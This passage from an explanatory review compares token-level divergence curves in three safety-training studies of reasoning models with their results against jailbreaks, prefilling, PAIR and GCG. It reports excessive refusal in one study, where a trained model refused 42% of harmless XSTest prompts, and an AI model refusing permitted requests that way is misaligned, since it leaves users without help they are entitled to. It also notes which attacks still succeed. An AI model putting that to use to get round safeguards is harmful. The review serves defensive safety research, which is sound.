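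Sun and colleagues avoid much of this problem by starting from models that already reason, mainly distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They first train on 100 reasoning examples in which the model assesses the request, identifies the intent, justifies a refusal, refuses and suggests something safer. They then use reinforcement learning with separate rewards for analysing risk in the reasoning, harmless content, agreement between reasoning and answer, and a useful reply. They take the sustained divergence on safety data as evidence of a "deep and persistent change" in both reasoning and answer.

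That is a reasonable reading of what the training did, but the ability to recover from a harmful start is a different property. The trained model has learned to analyse risk over many sentences where the original model would have planned an answer. If the safety data contain the trained model's own responses, each of those sentences adds divergence, and the curve stays high because the refusal is long and carefully argued. If they contain harmful responses, a high value at position 300 means the trained model's predictions still differ from the original model's after 299 harmful tokens. The paper doesn't specify which responses it used, so either could be true.

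Low divergence on general data doesn't rule out excessive caution towards harmless requests that sound dangerous. The 7-billion-parameter model in the main results refused 42% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 3% for the original model. Adding harmless but alarming requests to the training data reduced this to 10%, but the share of jailbreak prompts the model resisted on one benchmark also fell, from 98.4% to 95.6%.

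### Position and token type

Fu and colleagues measured divergence as part of a training method. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives a hidden instruction to refuse. The student receives only the request and writes a response, and training then reduces the divergence between the two at every token of that response. The student learns to behave as if it had the instruction. For the analysis, they compared the teacher with Qwen3-0.6B in three states: before training, after this training, and after supervised fine-tuning on safe responses that the model had generated itself. At each position they computed

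$$D_{\mathrm{sym}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)\big]$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's next-token distribution and $p_S$ the student's. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this has no upper limit. The usual reading of the curve is also reversed, because the teacher is the safer model: a low value here means that the student has absorbed the safety behaviour.

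Words such as "Sure" and "Certainly" stood out even after Fu and colleagues allowed for position. For each token type $v$ that appeared at least 15 times, the excess is

$$\text{excess}(v) = \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i:\,y_i=v}\big[D_i - \bar{D}(t_i)\big]$$

Here $n_v$ is the number of occurrences, $D_i$ is the divergence at occurrence $i$, and $\bar{D}(t_i)$ is the average divergence at position $t_i$ over all responses. Even after accounting for the early peak, the teacher and the untrained student therefore diverged most where the student was about to start complying.

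Reasoning models may have a second peak in divergence where the answer begins. Their reasoning tends to open with phrases such as "Okay, so", while "Sure" and "Certainly" are ways to begin an answer. If Qwen3 was reasoning in these responses, which the description doesn't specify, many of the high-divergence words would come right after the reasoning ends, hundreds of tokens in.

Averaging divergence by token position would hide such a peak. Suppose the answer is equally likely to begin at any token from 201 to 600, and its first token always has a divergence of 3 nats. That token then adds only 0.0075 nats to the average at each of those 400 positions. If positions were counted from the end of the reasoning instead, the full 3 nats would appear at a single position. None of the three studies plots its curve that way.

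Supervised fine-tuning left divergence from the teacher raised across the sequence, including the first tokens, while self-distillation lowered it there. This reduction was almost guaranteed, because self-distillation minimises that divergence and the 500 requests came from the same collection as the training data.

### Do the curves match the attacks?

Fu and colleagues come closest to a comparison, because they trained the same model in two ways and attacked both versions. The table gives average attack success rates on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench for Qwen3-0.6B, the only model with curves.

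| Attack | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreak templates | 42.5 | 12.8 | 9.9 |
| Prefilling | 51.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Persuasive rewording | 17.9 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| PAIR | 49.5 | 25.8 | 33.8 |

The self-distilled model was closer to the safe teacher, but it did better against two of the four attacks and worse against the other two. The largest difference was on PAIR, which rewrites the request over several rounds and succeeded 8 points more often against the self-distilled model. Two trained models are too few to establish a relationship between closeness to the teacher and resistance to attacks. The results do suggest that matching a safer teacher on ordinary harmful requests doesn't guarantee matching it on requests that an attacker has rewritten.

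The prefilling result held across all five reasoning models that Fu and colleagues trained. After self-distillation, no attempt succeeded on the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. But they used one short, generic opening, placed it inside the reasoning, and judged only the final answer, so the model could still change course in the rest of its reasoning. An opening placed at the start of the answer would leave much less room for that. In Struppek and colleagues' survey, varied prefills still succeeded against nearly every reasoning model.

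Ma and colleagues forced the models' decisions in 104 harmful conversations. When the untrained model had to write "refuse", every reply was safe, much as a refusal prefix makes a base model refuse. When the models had to write "comply", the untrained model's safety collapsed, but the trained models stayed far safer. The divergence curve doesn't predict this gap. It fades after the decision, which suggests that the trained and untrained models would write similar replies given the same decision. The curve is measured on text that contains no decision, so it couldn't show the difference.

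They then forced a refusal and prefilled the first tokens of a harmful reply. A few of these tokens undid most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model held up well against short prefills and weakened gradually as they grew longer, while the trained Qwen3 model ended up little better than its untrained version. Training on the decision can therefore deepen safety alignment in the reply too, though it did so reliably in only one of the two models.

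The tokens in the decision line mattered most. Removing that line from the method lowered safety on every benchmark, and made the model less safe than the original chat model against human-written attacks. Removing the assessment lowered safety much less. Training only on the tokens up to the decision still produced a robust model, though it refused somewhat more harmless requests.

Sun and colleagues report strong results against attacks that rewrite the request. PAIR succeeded about half the time against the original 7-billion-parameter model and never against the trained one. On another benchmark, GCG succeeded 4% of the time against their model and 11% to 16% of the time against three other safety-trained reasoning models. They did not test prefilling or changed decoding settings, the attacks to which a sustained divergence curve should be most relevant.

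None of these studies tests whether the height or shape of a divergence curve predicts the outcome of an attack. For reasoning models, such a test would need curves along both harmful reasoning and harmful answers, and prefills in both. It could show that a model's alignment is deep in its reasoning but shallow in its answer, a difference that a single curve counted from the first token would average out.
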